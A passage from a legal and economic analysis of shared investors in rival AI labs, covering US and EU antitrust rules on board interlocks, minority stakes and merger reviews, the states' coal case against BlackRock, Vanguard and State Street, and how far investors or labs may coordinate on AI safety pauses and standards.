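Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies, with exceptions for small companies and for those that compete in only a small part of their business. The antitrust agencies do not have to show that such an interlock caused harm. They also apply the rule to an investor that places different people on the two boards. The DOJ began an extensive review of interlocks in 2022, and several directors resigned. Ederer and Tecu observe that companies usually give up the director instead of fighting the DOJ in court.

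Several people and companies have given up actual or planned roles at OpenAI, though none admitted breaking the law. Elon Musk left its board in 2018, and OpenAI said this would remove a possible conflict with Tesla's growing AI work. Reid Hoffman, who was also a director of Microsoft, left in 2023 to avoid conflicts with his investments in other AI companies. Microsoft became a non-voting observer on the board after the crisis of November 2023, then gave up the role in July 2024 while regulators were examining its partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft said it no longer needed the seat because the new board had made good progress. Apple reportedly dropped a plan to take a similar role.

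Board observers are neither directors nor officers, so it is debatable how far section 8 applies to them. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, cites a joint submission by the FTC and DOJ and argues that the ban on interlocks is meant to prevent investors from using observers to steer a company's decisions. Documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that Microsoft's executives gave their views on who should join OpenAI's board during the 2023 crisis. Section 8 would not prevent this, because they could do it without holding a board seat.

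Shared directors can make illegal agreements easier to reach. In 2010, the DOJ settled with six technology companies that it accused of agreeing not to cold-call one another's employees. Ederer and Tecu cite a study by Herrera-Caicedo, Jeffers and Prager that found that directors shared by Apple, Google and other companies may have helped those companies communicate about reducing competition for workers.

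### Guidelines and filing rules

The 2023 Merger Guidelines, in which the FTC and DOJ name common ownership as a concern, are still in effect. JD Supra's *Here to Stay* reports that the leaders of both agencies confirmed this in February 2025, and Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, still treats them as current. The guidelines explain how the agencies assess deals, but courts do not have to follow them.

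Guideline 11 warns that an investor with a minority stake in a company may influence it, have less reason to compete with it, or learn its secrets. A stake can raise one of these concerns without the others. For example, Alphabet's stake in Anthropic carries almost no votes but still weakens Alphabet's reason to compete with it.

In February 2026, a federal judge in Texas struck down the 2025 filing rules, which required merging companies to give more information about their minority investors. An appeals court refused in March to keep the rules in force while the FTC appealed. The FTC then went back to the old form and made the new one voluntary, according to Greenfield, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *What's Old Is New Again*.

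The FTC (2026) asked for public comments on the form by May 26. National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers* reports that the appeal is on hold until December 31. The agencies hope to propose a new rule by the end of the year, according to Mondaq's *US M&A Activity* (2026). Until they have a new rule, they will routinely learn less about investors with stakes on both sides of a merger.

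### Two proposals

Einer Elhauge, a law professor at Harvard, argued in *Horizontal Shareholding* (2016) that the antitrust agencies can challenge common ownership under existing law. Section 7 prohibits share purchases that are likely to reduce competition substantially, and he reads the studies of airline fares as evidence that common ownership reduces competition in this way. He proposed that the agencies investigate any market where the MHHI is above 2,500 and shared owners account for more than 200 points of it.

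AI labs could easily meet that test. Three labs of equal size have an HHI of about 3,330 without counting shared owners. If each lab puts the same weight λ on the others' profits, shared owners add about 6,670 × λ points, so a λ of 0.03 is enough to add 200. If control equals ownership, the rough estimate of λ for Anthropic is 0.22, which would add about 1,470 points. But if control follows votes and λ is close to zero, shared owners would add almost nothing. The agencies would have to decide who controls the labs before they could apply the test.

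Scott Morton and Hovenkamp (2018) add that plaintiffs might not have to prove exactly how shared owners weaken competition if they can show that harm is likely. This would help in a case about index funds, whose influence leaves little evidence. Ederer and Tecu write that such a case might still fail because courts have little experience with the economic theory and may not accept the evidence for it. Courts may also hesitate to punish index funds, which build up their stakes gradually and do not choose which companies to buy.

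In *A Proposal to Limit the Anticompetitive Power of Institutional Investors* (2017), Eric Posner, Fiona Scott Morton and Glen Weyl suggested a simpler rule for industries with only a few large competitors. An institutional investor would be safe from government action under section 7 if it held shares in only one of those competitors, or if its holdings totaled no more than 1% of the industry. Index funds could hold more if they committed to being purely passive, meaning they would not talk to managers or use their votes to influence the outcome.

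Suppose an investor owns 6% of each of three labs. Each lab is worth $1 trillion and has a founder who owns 13% of it and no shares in the others, while everyone else's holdings are tiny. The investor's shares are worth $180 billion in total, and the limit of 1% of the industry is $30 billion. The investor could sell its shares in two labs and put the money into the third, sell $150 billion of shares and keep 1% of each lab, or run the holding as a passive index fund.

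The table shows λ for each choice, assuming that control equals ownership except for the passive fund, which has no control. The last column gives the racing hurdle in Gan's main scenario, where a higher hurdle means a faster race.

| Investor's holding | λ | Hurdle (% a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 6% of each lab, as now | 0.18 | 5.1 |
| 18% of one lab | 0 | 8.25 |
| 1% of each lab | 0.006 | 8.1 |
| 6% of each lab in a passive index fund | 0 | 8.25 |

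Every choice would restore almost all the rivalry between the labs. Posner and his colleagues want that result, but in Gan's scenario it removes nearly all the safety benefit of common ownership. Selling two labs to buy more of the third might increase the pressure to race, because that lab would gain a large owner with a strong interest in beating the others. The passive fund's effect is harder to judge, because λ would understate it if, as Schmalz argues, firms compete less hard when their largest owners say nothing.

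The proposal targeted asset managers, but applying its limits to every investor in OpenAI and Anthropic would affect Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia the most. A venture fund with 0.3% of each lab could keep both stakes. The rule would therefore not affect most of the 95 shared investors, but it would remove the few large overlapping stakes that contribute most to λ.

Investors would give up some protection against risk. Posner and his colleagues argue that they would lose little by owning just one airline, since they could still own companies in every other industry. An investor in AI could lose more. Suppose one of the three labs will be worth $3 trillion and the other two nothing, and nobody can tell which will win. An investor with 6% of each is sure of $180 billion, while an investor with 18% of one has a one-in-three chance of $540 billion and otherwise gets nothing.

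In 2017, the US agencies cautioned against general limits on common ownership because they could make it harder for ordinary savers to spread their risk. José Azar describes a conflict between three goals: diversified portfolios, companies that follow their shareholders' wishes, and competition. Fully achieving any two means compromising on the third. Posner and his colleagues propose protecting competition by making large investors choose between diversification and influence.

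The rule also requires someone to decide which companies belong to the industry. An agency that counted only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as frontier developers would have to revise its list whenever another company caught up. If it counted every company that sells a chatbot, the industry might not be concentrated enough for the rule to apply.

### Reviews of AI partnerships

In January 2024, the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Alphabet and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, Amazon's investment in Anthropic at $8 billion and Google's investment in Anthropic at $2.55 billion.

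The three cloud companies received shares in the labs and rights to some of their revenue. Some also gained rights to be consulted or to receive exclusive treatment. The labs had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services, and the investors could see confidential information about the labs' models, finances and customers. The FTC pointed out that all three cloud companies also build their own AI, so they could use this information to compete with the labs they had funded.

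The FTC's study draws no conclusion about whether anyone broke the law. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) calls the study's significance uncertain because the FTC prepared it under President Biden, while President Trump's administration has stressed innovation and global leadership in AI.

Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, counts eight transactions between technology companies and AI developers that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023, and reports that nearly all fell outside merger law. Merger law usually depends on whether one company has gained lasting control over another, and a minority stake combined with a supply contract often does not give that control.

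The UK came closest to treating Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal when one company gains "material influence" over another, or when existing influence grows into control. The CMA found that Microsoft already had a high degree of material influence through its investment, its supply of computing power and its license to OpenAI's technology. It still had to decide whether that influence had grown into control.

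The CMA decided that Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI, partly because OpenAI had become less dependent on it. OpenAI had raised money from other investors and could buy computing power elsewhere if Microsoft refused to supply it. This reasoning made sense for a review of Microsoft's control, but a lab that takes money from more technology companies may also end up sharing more owners with its rivals. OpenAI's later deals with Amazon and Nvidia made it less dependent on Microsoft but gave it more investors in common with Anthropic.

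Germany's Federal Cartel Office also concluded that merger law did not cover the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI. It thought Microsoft had gained significant influence over OpenAI, but that OpenAI did too little business in Germany at the time. The European Commission said in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. A separate EU procedure over Microsoft's purchase of assets from Inflection, another AI start-up, also closed without a full review.

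Brazil was the main exception. Its competition authority ordered a review of Microsoft's deal with Inflection because the deal resembled an ordinary acquisition in substance, even though it was below the usual revenue threshold. But in 2026 the authority decided that three other AI deals, including Microsoft's investment in the French developer Mistral, fell outside merger law.

In 2026, competition authorities have mostly challenged how large companies treat their rivals and have left the shareholdings in place. In June, for example, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp's business service for competing AI assistants. Sharma reports that the FTC is examining Microsoft's AI and cloud practices.

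### Should investors have to sell?

Sharma argues that large technology companies' stakes in AI labs have weakened competition, and wants the agencies to make the companies sell them. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its reported earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Sharma also fears that if one AI company failed, the losses would spread through its shareholders, so selling the stakes would limit the damage from a crash.

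Shishene Jing, who worked on the FTC's study and owns shares in Nvidia and Microsoft, warns that when chips are scarce, Nvidia could favor the labs it partly owns. Jing knows of no public evidence that it has done so. A lab that Nvidia refused to supply would have trouble winning in court, because the Supreme Court has limited the duty of dominant companies to deal with others.

Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, argues that partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs divide the work efficiently. Cloud companies supply money and data centers, while labs supply expertise in building models. A lab that had to raise all its own capital and build its own infrastructure might never enter the market, so the partnerships may create competitors. OpenAI, for example, has become a threat to Google in search. Barnett also observes that labs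 usually work with several cloud companies, which makes it harder for any one cloud company to cut off a lab or shut out rivals.

This is a good reply to the worry that cloud companies will exclude competitors, but it does not answer the concern about common ownership. An investor can help two labs enter the market and then prefer that they compete less fiercely. The labs also came to share large owners through the funding from several companies that Barnett welcomes.

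After winning its case over Google's search monopoly, the DOJ asked the court in November 2024 to make Google sell its investments in AI companies, including Anthropic. In March 2025, the DOJ asked instead for advance notice of new AI investments, saying that a forced sale could have unintended consequences.

Forcing Amazon and Alphabet to sell their shares in Anthropic would remove one reason for them to compete less aggressively with it. It would have little effect on how hard Anthropic competes with them, because the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would still control Anthropic.

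Even if the companies sold their shares, contracts could still link rival labs. Jing describes a $45 billion agreement under which SpaceX, which owns xAI, supplies Anthropic with computing power. The agreement does not require either company to own shares in the other, but SpaceX might avoid competing too hard with a customer that pays it so much.

### Minority stakes in Europe

The European Commission considered common ownership in 2017, when it reviewed the merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont. The same large investors owned shares in most of the major pesticide makers, so the Commission reasoned that the usual measures of concentration probably overstated how much the companies competed, including in research. It treated this as part of the background to its decision, and approved the merger after DuPont agreed to sell much of its pesticide business and most of its pesticide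 research organization.

Ederer and Tecu regard the decision as an exception because authorities do not routinely consider shared institutional investors when they review mergers. They also note that common ownership can make a merger either more or less harmful. If shared owners have already weakened competition between two companies, for example, a merger between them removes less competition. The Commission published draft merger guidelines in April 2026 and expects to finish them around the end of the year, according to Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026).

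A lawful stake in a competitor can lead to an illegal agreement, as a later case shows. Delivery Hero, a German food-delivery company, bought a minority stake in its Spanish competitor Glovo in 2018 and took control of it in 2022. In the years between, the two companies agreed not to recruit each other's staff, exchanged sensitive commercial information and divided national markets between them. The European Commission fined them €329 million in June 2025. It said that owning part of a competitor is not illegal in itself, but Delivery Hero's stake had made these contacts possible.

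Delivery Hero owned shares in a competitor, as Alphabet does in Anthropic. The FTC's study found that partnerships may let cloud companies and labs place engineers in each other's offices and share performance data. These arrangements can serve ordinary business purposes, but they also give competitors regular opportunities to exchange secrets or agree not to compete.

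## May shared owners ask rival labs to slow down or adopt the same safeguards?

An investor may usually ask rival labs about their safety measures. The legal risk begins when the labs reach an understanding with one another, even if they never meet and each speaks only to the investor. A joint pause is the riskiest request, because US courts usually treat an agreement to limit output like an agreement to fix prices, and they do not accept safety as a defense.

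### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. A plaintiff must show that at least two separate parties agreed, so section 1 does not cover what one party does on its own, however much customers lose.

Courts can infer an agreement from how companies behave, even if they signed nothing. But companies that merely watch and copy one another have not agreed. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of conspiring to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company could have had its own reasons not to expand. Plaintiffs therefore look for "plus factors", such as private messages between rivals, or a decision that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same.

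Two labs could probably slow down lawfully if each watched the other's releases and held back for as long as the other did. Fudenberg and Koh model this kind of tacit understanding. If a shared investor explained the plan to both labs and collected their promises, a court could conclude that an agreement existed.

The Supreme Court held in 1984 that a company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other, because they are really one firm. If regulators had allowed the purchase, someone who owned two labs outright could therefore probably set one pace for both, but an investor with 10% of each does not have that freedom.

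Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can reply that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can then argue that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefits. Defendants win most of these cases.

Other agreements are automatically illegal, or illegal "per se". If rivals agree to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, the plaintiff does not have to prove that the agreement harmed competition, and the defendants cannot defend it by arguing that it was justified. Prosecutors can seek up to ten years in prison for the people involved.

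Customers can also sue for three times their losses, and can collect the whole sum from any one defendant. If an unlawful pause cost customers $2 billion, they could claim $6 billion from a venture fund that helped arrange it, even if the fund owned only 0.3% of each lab. The fund would have no right under federal law to make the labs pay a share.

### When a third party connects the rivals

In a hub-and-spoke agreement, rivals coordinate through a supplier, customer or investor, called the hub. The hub's dealings with each rival are the spokes. To prove a single conspiracy, a plaintiff must also show a "rim", meaning an understanding among the rivals themselves. Without a rim, courts treat the dealings as separate agreements and judge them under the rule of reason.

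*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) shows how little contact between rivals a court may need to infer an agreement. A Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for films that the chain had already shown. Each letter named all eight recipients. The distributors largely complied, though nobody produced direct evidence that they had discussed the request with one another. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement because each distributor knew the others had received the same request, and each risked losing business if it complied alone.

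Toys "R" Us provided more direct evidence in the 1990s. It sold about a fifth of the toys in the United States and wanted manufacturers to stop selling the toys it stocked to warehouse clubs such as Costco. The manufacturers did not want to give up those sales unless their rivals did too, so Toys "R" Us passed assurances between them. In 2000, an appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that it had organised a boycott.

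Before Apple launched its e-book store in 2010, Amazon was selling many new e-books for $9.99, which publishers thought too low. Apple signed contracts that let five large publishers set their own prices, up to caps that were often $12.99 or $14.99, and gave them strong reasons to demand similar terms from Amazon. Apple also told publishers how many of the others had signed. It argued that it had merely signed separate contracts, but an appeals court upheld the antitrust finding against it in 2015, and Apple paid $450 million.

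In these cases, the rivals wanted to know what the others would do before committing. A lab willing to pause only if its rivals paused would also want to know their plans, and a shared investor would be well placed to tell it.

### Why safety is a weak defense

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the main obstacle to a safety defense. The Society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss prices with a customer until the customer had chosen an engineer. The Society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners, and that badly designed buildings and bridges could kill people.

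The Supreme Court held that defendants cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. The Court did not consider whether the Society was right about the danger. It added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

The safety case for slowing an AI race has the same form as the Society's argument, since it rests on the claim that rivalry makes labs take fewer precautions. Stronger evidence about the risk would not solve the legal problem. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about limits on benefits for college athletes, the Supreme Court again rejected the argument that a restraint should be excused because it serves important social goals.

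In 1993, one appeals court was more flexible and told a lower court to consider the educational benefits of an agreement among elite universities to coordinate financial aid. But the appeals court relied partly on the universities' charitable purpose. Investors in a trillion-dollar company would struggle to claim such a purpose, even if the company were a public benefit corporation.

*Professional Engineers* leaves more room for safety standards. The Court accepted that ethical rules can promote competition, and defendants may argue that a rule makes a market work better. Customers who cannot judge a model's safety may buy more AI if every lab reports results from the same tests. A lab could defend a testing standard on this ground, but not by arguing that customers should have fewer advanced models to choose from.

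How an organisation adopts a standard also matters. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted against approving plastic pipes. The Supreme Court refused to protect the steel-pipe makers from an antitrust claim. It recognised that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure keeps companies with a stake in the result from biasing it.

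### The states' case against the Big Three

In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, claiming that they had used their shares in coal companies to cut coal production. Two more states joined later. The case involved eight listed coal companies, according to *Texas reaches $30M settlement in coal suit against Vanguard* (Farah, 2026). The three firms together often held 25% to 35% of a major coal producer, according to A&O Shearman's *Eastern District Of Texas Denies Motion To Dismiss Coordinated Stewardship Complaint*.

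A simplified example shows why such an investor might want every coal company to produce less. Suppose eight companies each sell 10 million tons of coal at a profit of $5 a ton. If one cuts its output by 10% and the price stays the same, its profit falls by $5 million. If all eight cut by 10% and the price rises by $2 a ton, each sells 9 million tons at a profit of $7 a ton and earns $63 million instead of $50 million. An investor with 30% of every company would gain about $31 million.

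The states' section 1 claim centers on an agreement among the three investors to jointly press the coal companies. This differs from a hub-and-spoke case, in which the rivals themselves reach an understanding. The states also rely on section 7 and seek damages, fines and an order that could force the investors to sell shares, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*.

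As evidence, the states point to two climate initiatives, Climate Action 100+ and the Net Zero Asset Managers Initiative, whose members publicly committed to using their influence as shareholders to reduce emissions. The states also cite meetings with coal companies' managers and votes against directors whose companies had disclosed too little about climate risks. They separately accuse BlackRock of using money from its ordinary funds to pursue climate goals after promising to seek only financial returns.

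The Texas Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Paxton Secures Historic, Industry-Changing Agreement with Vanguard*, calls the arrangement a cartel led by BlackRock that brought its members "massive profits". BlackRock denies wrongdoing. The three investors asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that they were passive, that they had not acted together, and that the states had not shown that competition fell.

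In a May 2025 statement to the court, the Justice Department and the FTC supported the states. Ederer and Tecu report that the agencies saw no protection for investors who use shares in competing companies to encourage lower output across the market.

On 1 August 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle let the federal antitrust claims proceed. He found that the states had plausibly alleged pressure on the coal companies and an agreement among the investors. He relied on the investors' similar actions at similar times, such as joining a climate initiative, and on other circumstances suggesting an agreement, including their "shared moral imperative to combat climate change". He also accepted, at that stage, that the exemption for passive investors did not protect them.

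Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025) adds that the judge considered how the investors' votes on disclosure aligned. Gail Slater, then the Justice Department's antitrust chief, welcomed the decision, according to MLex's *DOJ's Slater lauds denial of BlackRock's move to dismiss* (2025).

The ruling does not establish that the investors did anything illegal because, as ESG Dive reports, the judge had to assume that the states' allegations were true. The states allege that coal output fell and prices rose in some markets between 2019 and 2022, but the pandemic and the war in Ukraine also disrupted energy markets in those years. Each investor might have joined the climate initiatives on its own to attract clients who cared about climate change.

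Vanguard settled in February 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. It paid $29.5 million, which is about a year's fees on $33 billion of savings at the 0.09% that the average US stock index fund charged in 2016. It also accepted limits on its behavior for five years, and these probably matter more than the money. Under the agreement, Vanguard will:

- vote and talk to companies solely to further the financial interests of its funds' investors
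- not press any company to reduce its carbon emissions
- not threaten to sell shares to influence a company
- stay out of organisations that advocate output or emissions targets

Vanguard also promised not to direct companies' business strategies, nominate directors or submit shareholder proposals, according to Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026). It must give the states documents and witnesses for their case against the other two investors.

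BlackRock and State Street then tried to narrow the claims, arguing that electricity customers were too far removed from the coal market (Perera 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Push To Trim Red State AGs' Suit*). By 2 November 2026, the judge had narrowed the case but let Iowa and Nebraska continue with claims on behalf of their electricity consumers (Jarvis 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*).

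In elections the next day, Democrats won the attorney general's office in Texas, Iowa and Kansas, three of the 13 states that are suing. Texas's next attorney general, Nathan Johnson, promised to examine every pending lawsuit (The Straits Times, *Democratic attorney-general wins could reshape US lawsuits on abortion, immigration and more*). Antitrust observers said these wins could doom the case (Koenig, 2026, *AG Flips May Expand Dem Coalitions, Imperil BlackRock Case*).

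The outgoing attorney general, Ken Paxton, had dropped almost two dozen suits by the start of December. The Gilmer Mirror's *Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson says he’ll scrutinize Paxton’s tenure* (2026) names several of them, but not the coal case. Johnson, his successor, calls antitrust enforcement one of his priorities, so he might not drop the coal case. If he did, the other states could try to continue it.

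### Mining less coal and training fewer models

An investor who asked every lab to train less would be making a request much like the one the states describe. In both cases, a company that holds back alone may lose business to its rivals, but companies can avoid that loss by holding back together. The stated aim of both requests is to prevent a harm that falls partly on people outside the industry. Judge Kernodle treated a shared concern about climate change as evidence that the investors had agreed, and another judge could treat a shared fear of AI catastrophe the same way.

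But an AI lab's output is much harder to define than a coal mine's. A mine that cuts production sells less coal, whereas a lab that pauses training can keep selling its existing models. If the racing labs in Gan's main scenario cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to 10%, they could use 85% to serve customers, up from 45%. Customers might then pay less for today's models but wait longer for better ones.

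Whether this counts as a cut in output depends partly on how a court defines the market. If the market is all AI services, the court might find that output had grown, but if it is only the most capable models, or the research needed to build them, the court could find that the labs had stopped supplying something customers wanted.

*Michigan v. BP*, decided in September 2026, gives some support to the broader view. Michigan accused oil companies of suppressing renewable energy. Mondaq's *Michigan's Novel Antitrust Climate Suit Against Energy Companies Dismissed* explains that the court considered markets that included both fossil fuels and renewables, and that Michigan had not alleged a fall in total output in those markets. The court also held that less innovation and variety were not antitrust injuries unless customers paid more or output fell.

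That decision would only partly reassure investors, because it concerned Michigan's right to sue. The Justice Department does not have to show that it suffered an antitrust injury. In 1969, it sued the big US carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls, and they settled without admitting guilt. In 1986, the Supreme Court ruled against dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, although they claimed to be protecting patients. Rivals can therefore break the law by jointly withholding a better product or a useful service, even if they sell as much as before.

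AI customers could also find it easier to claim damages than electricity customers in the coal case, because many people and companies buy access directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The electricity customers paid for coal only indirectly, through power companies.

The investors also differ, because Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI and own shares in labs that compete with them, whereas the Big Three own shares in coal companies but do not mine coal. If Alphabet asked Anthropic to train more slowly in return for slowing its own Gemini models, a plaintiff would not need a hub-and-spoke theory, because the two companies are competitors. A fund that only invests in AI labs has more legal freedom to raise these subjects with them.

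### Five requests, from safest to riskiest

In *Antitrust for Institutional Investors* (2018), Edward Rock and Daniel Rubinfeld doubt that ordinary shareholding weakens competition, but warn investors not to help rivals coordinate. Their proposal, which courts need not follow, would protect an investor from antitrust liability if the investor owns less than 15% of a company, has no representative on its board and limits itself to normal corporate governance.

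In the coal case, each of the Big Three could have met the 15% limit, since their combined 25% to 35%, split equally, is about 8% to 12% each. The dispute would then depend on whether their pressure counted as normal governance. Among AI investors, the proposal would not protect a venture firm with a board seat, however few shares it owned, or Microsoft, which owns about 23% of OpenAI.

**Asking one lab to publish its safety policy** carries very little risk under section 1. Even if the investor and the lab reach an understanding, they are not rivals, so a plaintiff would have to prove under the rule of reason that publishing the policy harmed competition. The investor can lower the risk further by explaining how the policy protects that lab's value and by leaving rivals out of the conversation.

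The policy should not reveal when the lab plans to train or release its next model. The plaintiffs in the coal case object partly because the investors wanted companies to disclose future output. The judge also cited votes about climate disclosure, so even a harmless request could later become evidence of a larger scheme.

**Putting the same question to each lab separately.** The labs face little antitrust risk if each decides for itself how to answer. The investor looks more like the hub of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, but such a conspiracy requires an understanding among the labs. In *Interstate Circuit*, a cinema chain showed each film distributor who else had received its request. The investor should not do the same, and it should not pass on the labs' answers or make its support depend on all of them agreeing.

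The legal risk also depends on what the owners ask for. Whatever its rivals do, a lab can benefit from deciding who can stop a dangerous training run, so a court would have little reason to infer an agreement if several labs did this. Slowing down training may make sense for a lab only if its rivals slow down too, so a court could have more reason to infer an agreement if several labs did so.

Investors should also be careful about preparing the question together, because the coal case concerns an alleged agreement among investors. After investigating a campaign to elect environmentally minded directors at ExxonMobil, the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned that investors who act together may face more scrutiny, according to Law360's *SEC Says Climate-Tied Investor Actions May Pose Legal Risk*.

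If a shared owner **asked all the labs to adopt a published outside standard**, each lab would know that its rivals had received the same request, so a court could more easily find an agreement. The investor, the labs and perhaps the organisation that wrote the standard could all face a claim. A court would probably apply the rule of reason to a standard for testing models or protecting them from theft. A standard that capped computing power for training would look much more like a limit on output.

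The risk is lower if independent experts write the standard through an open procedure and each lab remains free to reject or exceed it and to set its own prices and release dates. The investor should not organise punishment for labs that reject the standard, for example by persuading chip suppliers not to sell to them, because that could turn a voluntary standard into a boycott.

Labs already cooperate on safety through the Frontier Model Forum. Its members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). An investor could point a lab to work that such an organisation has published without negotiating its contents.

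**Telling one lab what another plans.** Suppose a fund learns that OpenAI will release its next model three months late and tells Anthropic, hoping Anthropic will use the time to run more tests. US courts usually judge information exchanges under the rule of reason, but they also treat them as evidence of a more restrictive agreement. If OpenAI expected the fund to pass on the news and Anthropic delayed its own model in response, the fund would resemble Toys "R" Us, which carried assurances between manufacturers.

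If OpenAI knew nothing about the disclosure, it would probably not be part of any agreement. The fund could still face a lawsuit for breaking a promise of confidentiality. Assigning separate partners to each lab reduces the chance of a leak.

Sharing warnings about dangers is safer than sharing news about schedules. Felstead lists sharing reports of accidents and near misses as one way labs could cooperate. An independent body could remove commercial details from a warning before passing it to every lab, so that the labs learned about a security flaw but not when the affected model would go on sale.

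If a shared owner asked all the labs to pause together and they agreed, the owner and the labs could all face a section 1 case, and a court might well find the agreement illegal per se. Even if the labs refused, the FTC could accuse the owner of inviting them to collude. In 2006, the FTC settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with stock analysts to signal that the company would raise prices if its rival cooperated.

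Felstead describes a narrower agreement, in which labs would pause only if a system crossed certain safety thresholds. Outside evaluators could check whether a system had crossed them, and the pause could cover only the dangerous work. These limits would help the labs argue that the agreement should be judged under the rule of reason, but would not make it clearly legal. Exemptions and government-backed agreements might offer more protection.

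A lab could more safely promise to pause if its own AI system failed a test, without waiting for its rivals to promise the same. But in Gan's model, such promises achieve much less when only some labs make them.

Uncertainty about the law may also prevent cooperation that a court would allow. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators to explain how AI companies could coordinate on safety under existing antitrust law. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter labs from cooperating, even if they would win.

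### European rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. It can cover US labs and their investors if their conduct affects competition in the EU. A concerted practice is a looser form of coordination than an agreement. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile operators, the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough.

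When a company receives a rival's confidential plans and stays in the market, EU courts presume that it takes those plans into account. A fund that told Anthropic about OpenAI's release date could therefore create a legal problem for Anthropic even if nobody had promised anything.

In 2016, the Court of Justice considered a case in which travel agencies were sent a message through a Lithuanian booking system saying that the system would cap their online discounts at 3%. The Court held that national courts could presume that agencies had taken part in a concerted practice if they knew about the message and did not object. A lab that received an investor's proposal for a joint slowdown would therefore be wise to reject it in writing or report it to the authorities.

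Investors can be liable under Article 101 even if they don't build AI. In 2015, the Court upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consulting firm that had organised meetings for cartels of chemical companies but sold no chemicals itself. An investor who arranged a pause among labs would have a similar role.

An investor can also be liable for an agreement it did not arrange, if it controls one of the companies. Goldman Sachs shared responsibility for a €37 million fine on the cable maker Prysmian, which one of its funds had owned during a cartel. The EU courts presumed that Goldman Sachs had decisive influence because it could cast all the votes attached to Prysmian's shares. A fund with 1% of a lab would not normally have that control.

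The European Commission has also punished rivals for holding back a technology. In 2021, it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The companies' cars met the legal limits, but the technology could have done more. Labs that agreed not to train models above a certain capability would have to explain why their agreement was different.

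Article 101 allows some restrictive agreements if they improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, go no further than necessary and leave enough competition. Labs could try to defend a shared testing method on these grounds. A general pause would be harder to defend because it would delay technical progress and could remove competition to develop the next model.

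## Which legal routes could allow rival labs to coordinate on safety?

Any lab may slow down by its own decision. The legal difficulty begins when it wants its rivals to promise the same. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX backed it the same day. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* sets out its three steps:

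1. Independent evaluators work inside each lab, with access much like an employee's.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits. If a model showed a dangerous ability, for example, it would have to pass certain safety checks before the lab developed it further. The limits could also cover computing power for training and the use of AI to improve AI.
3. Governments, including undemocratic ones, agree on limits and allow inspections.

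Anthropic committed to the first step alone, since a lab can give evaluators access without an agreement with its rivals. Amodei called parts of the second step "legally challenging" and suggested in a footnote that the government might mediate or waive antitrust rules. Employees of AI companies discussed the subject in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

A lawsuit filed within days accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Elon Musk's lab is now called, of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). This is only an allegation, but permission from antitrust agencies may not be enough, because private plaintiffs can sue too.

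Felstead examines a pausing scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it, and the other labs stop work on similar models until the danger is under control. The legal risk depends on why the other labs stop:

- If they respond only to public pressure and have promised nothing, the risk is low.
- If they have signed a contract with one another, a court may treat it as an agreement to limit output, which is automatically illegal.
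- If each has signed a separate contract with the same auditor, the risk is still serious, because one lab's failed test holds back its rivals. Objective tests and an independent auditor would give the labs a better argument for the rule of reason.
- If a law requires them to stop, they do not violate antitrust law by obeying it.

The table lists the routes that could make cooperation safer without such a law, along with the route of asking for one.

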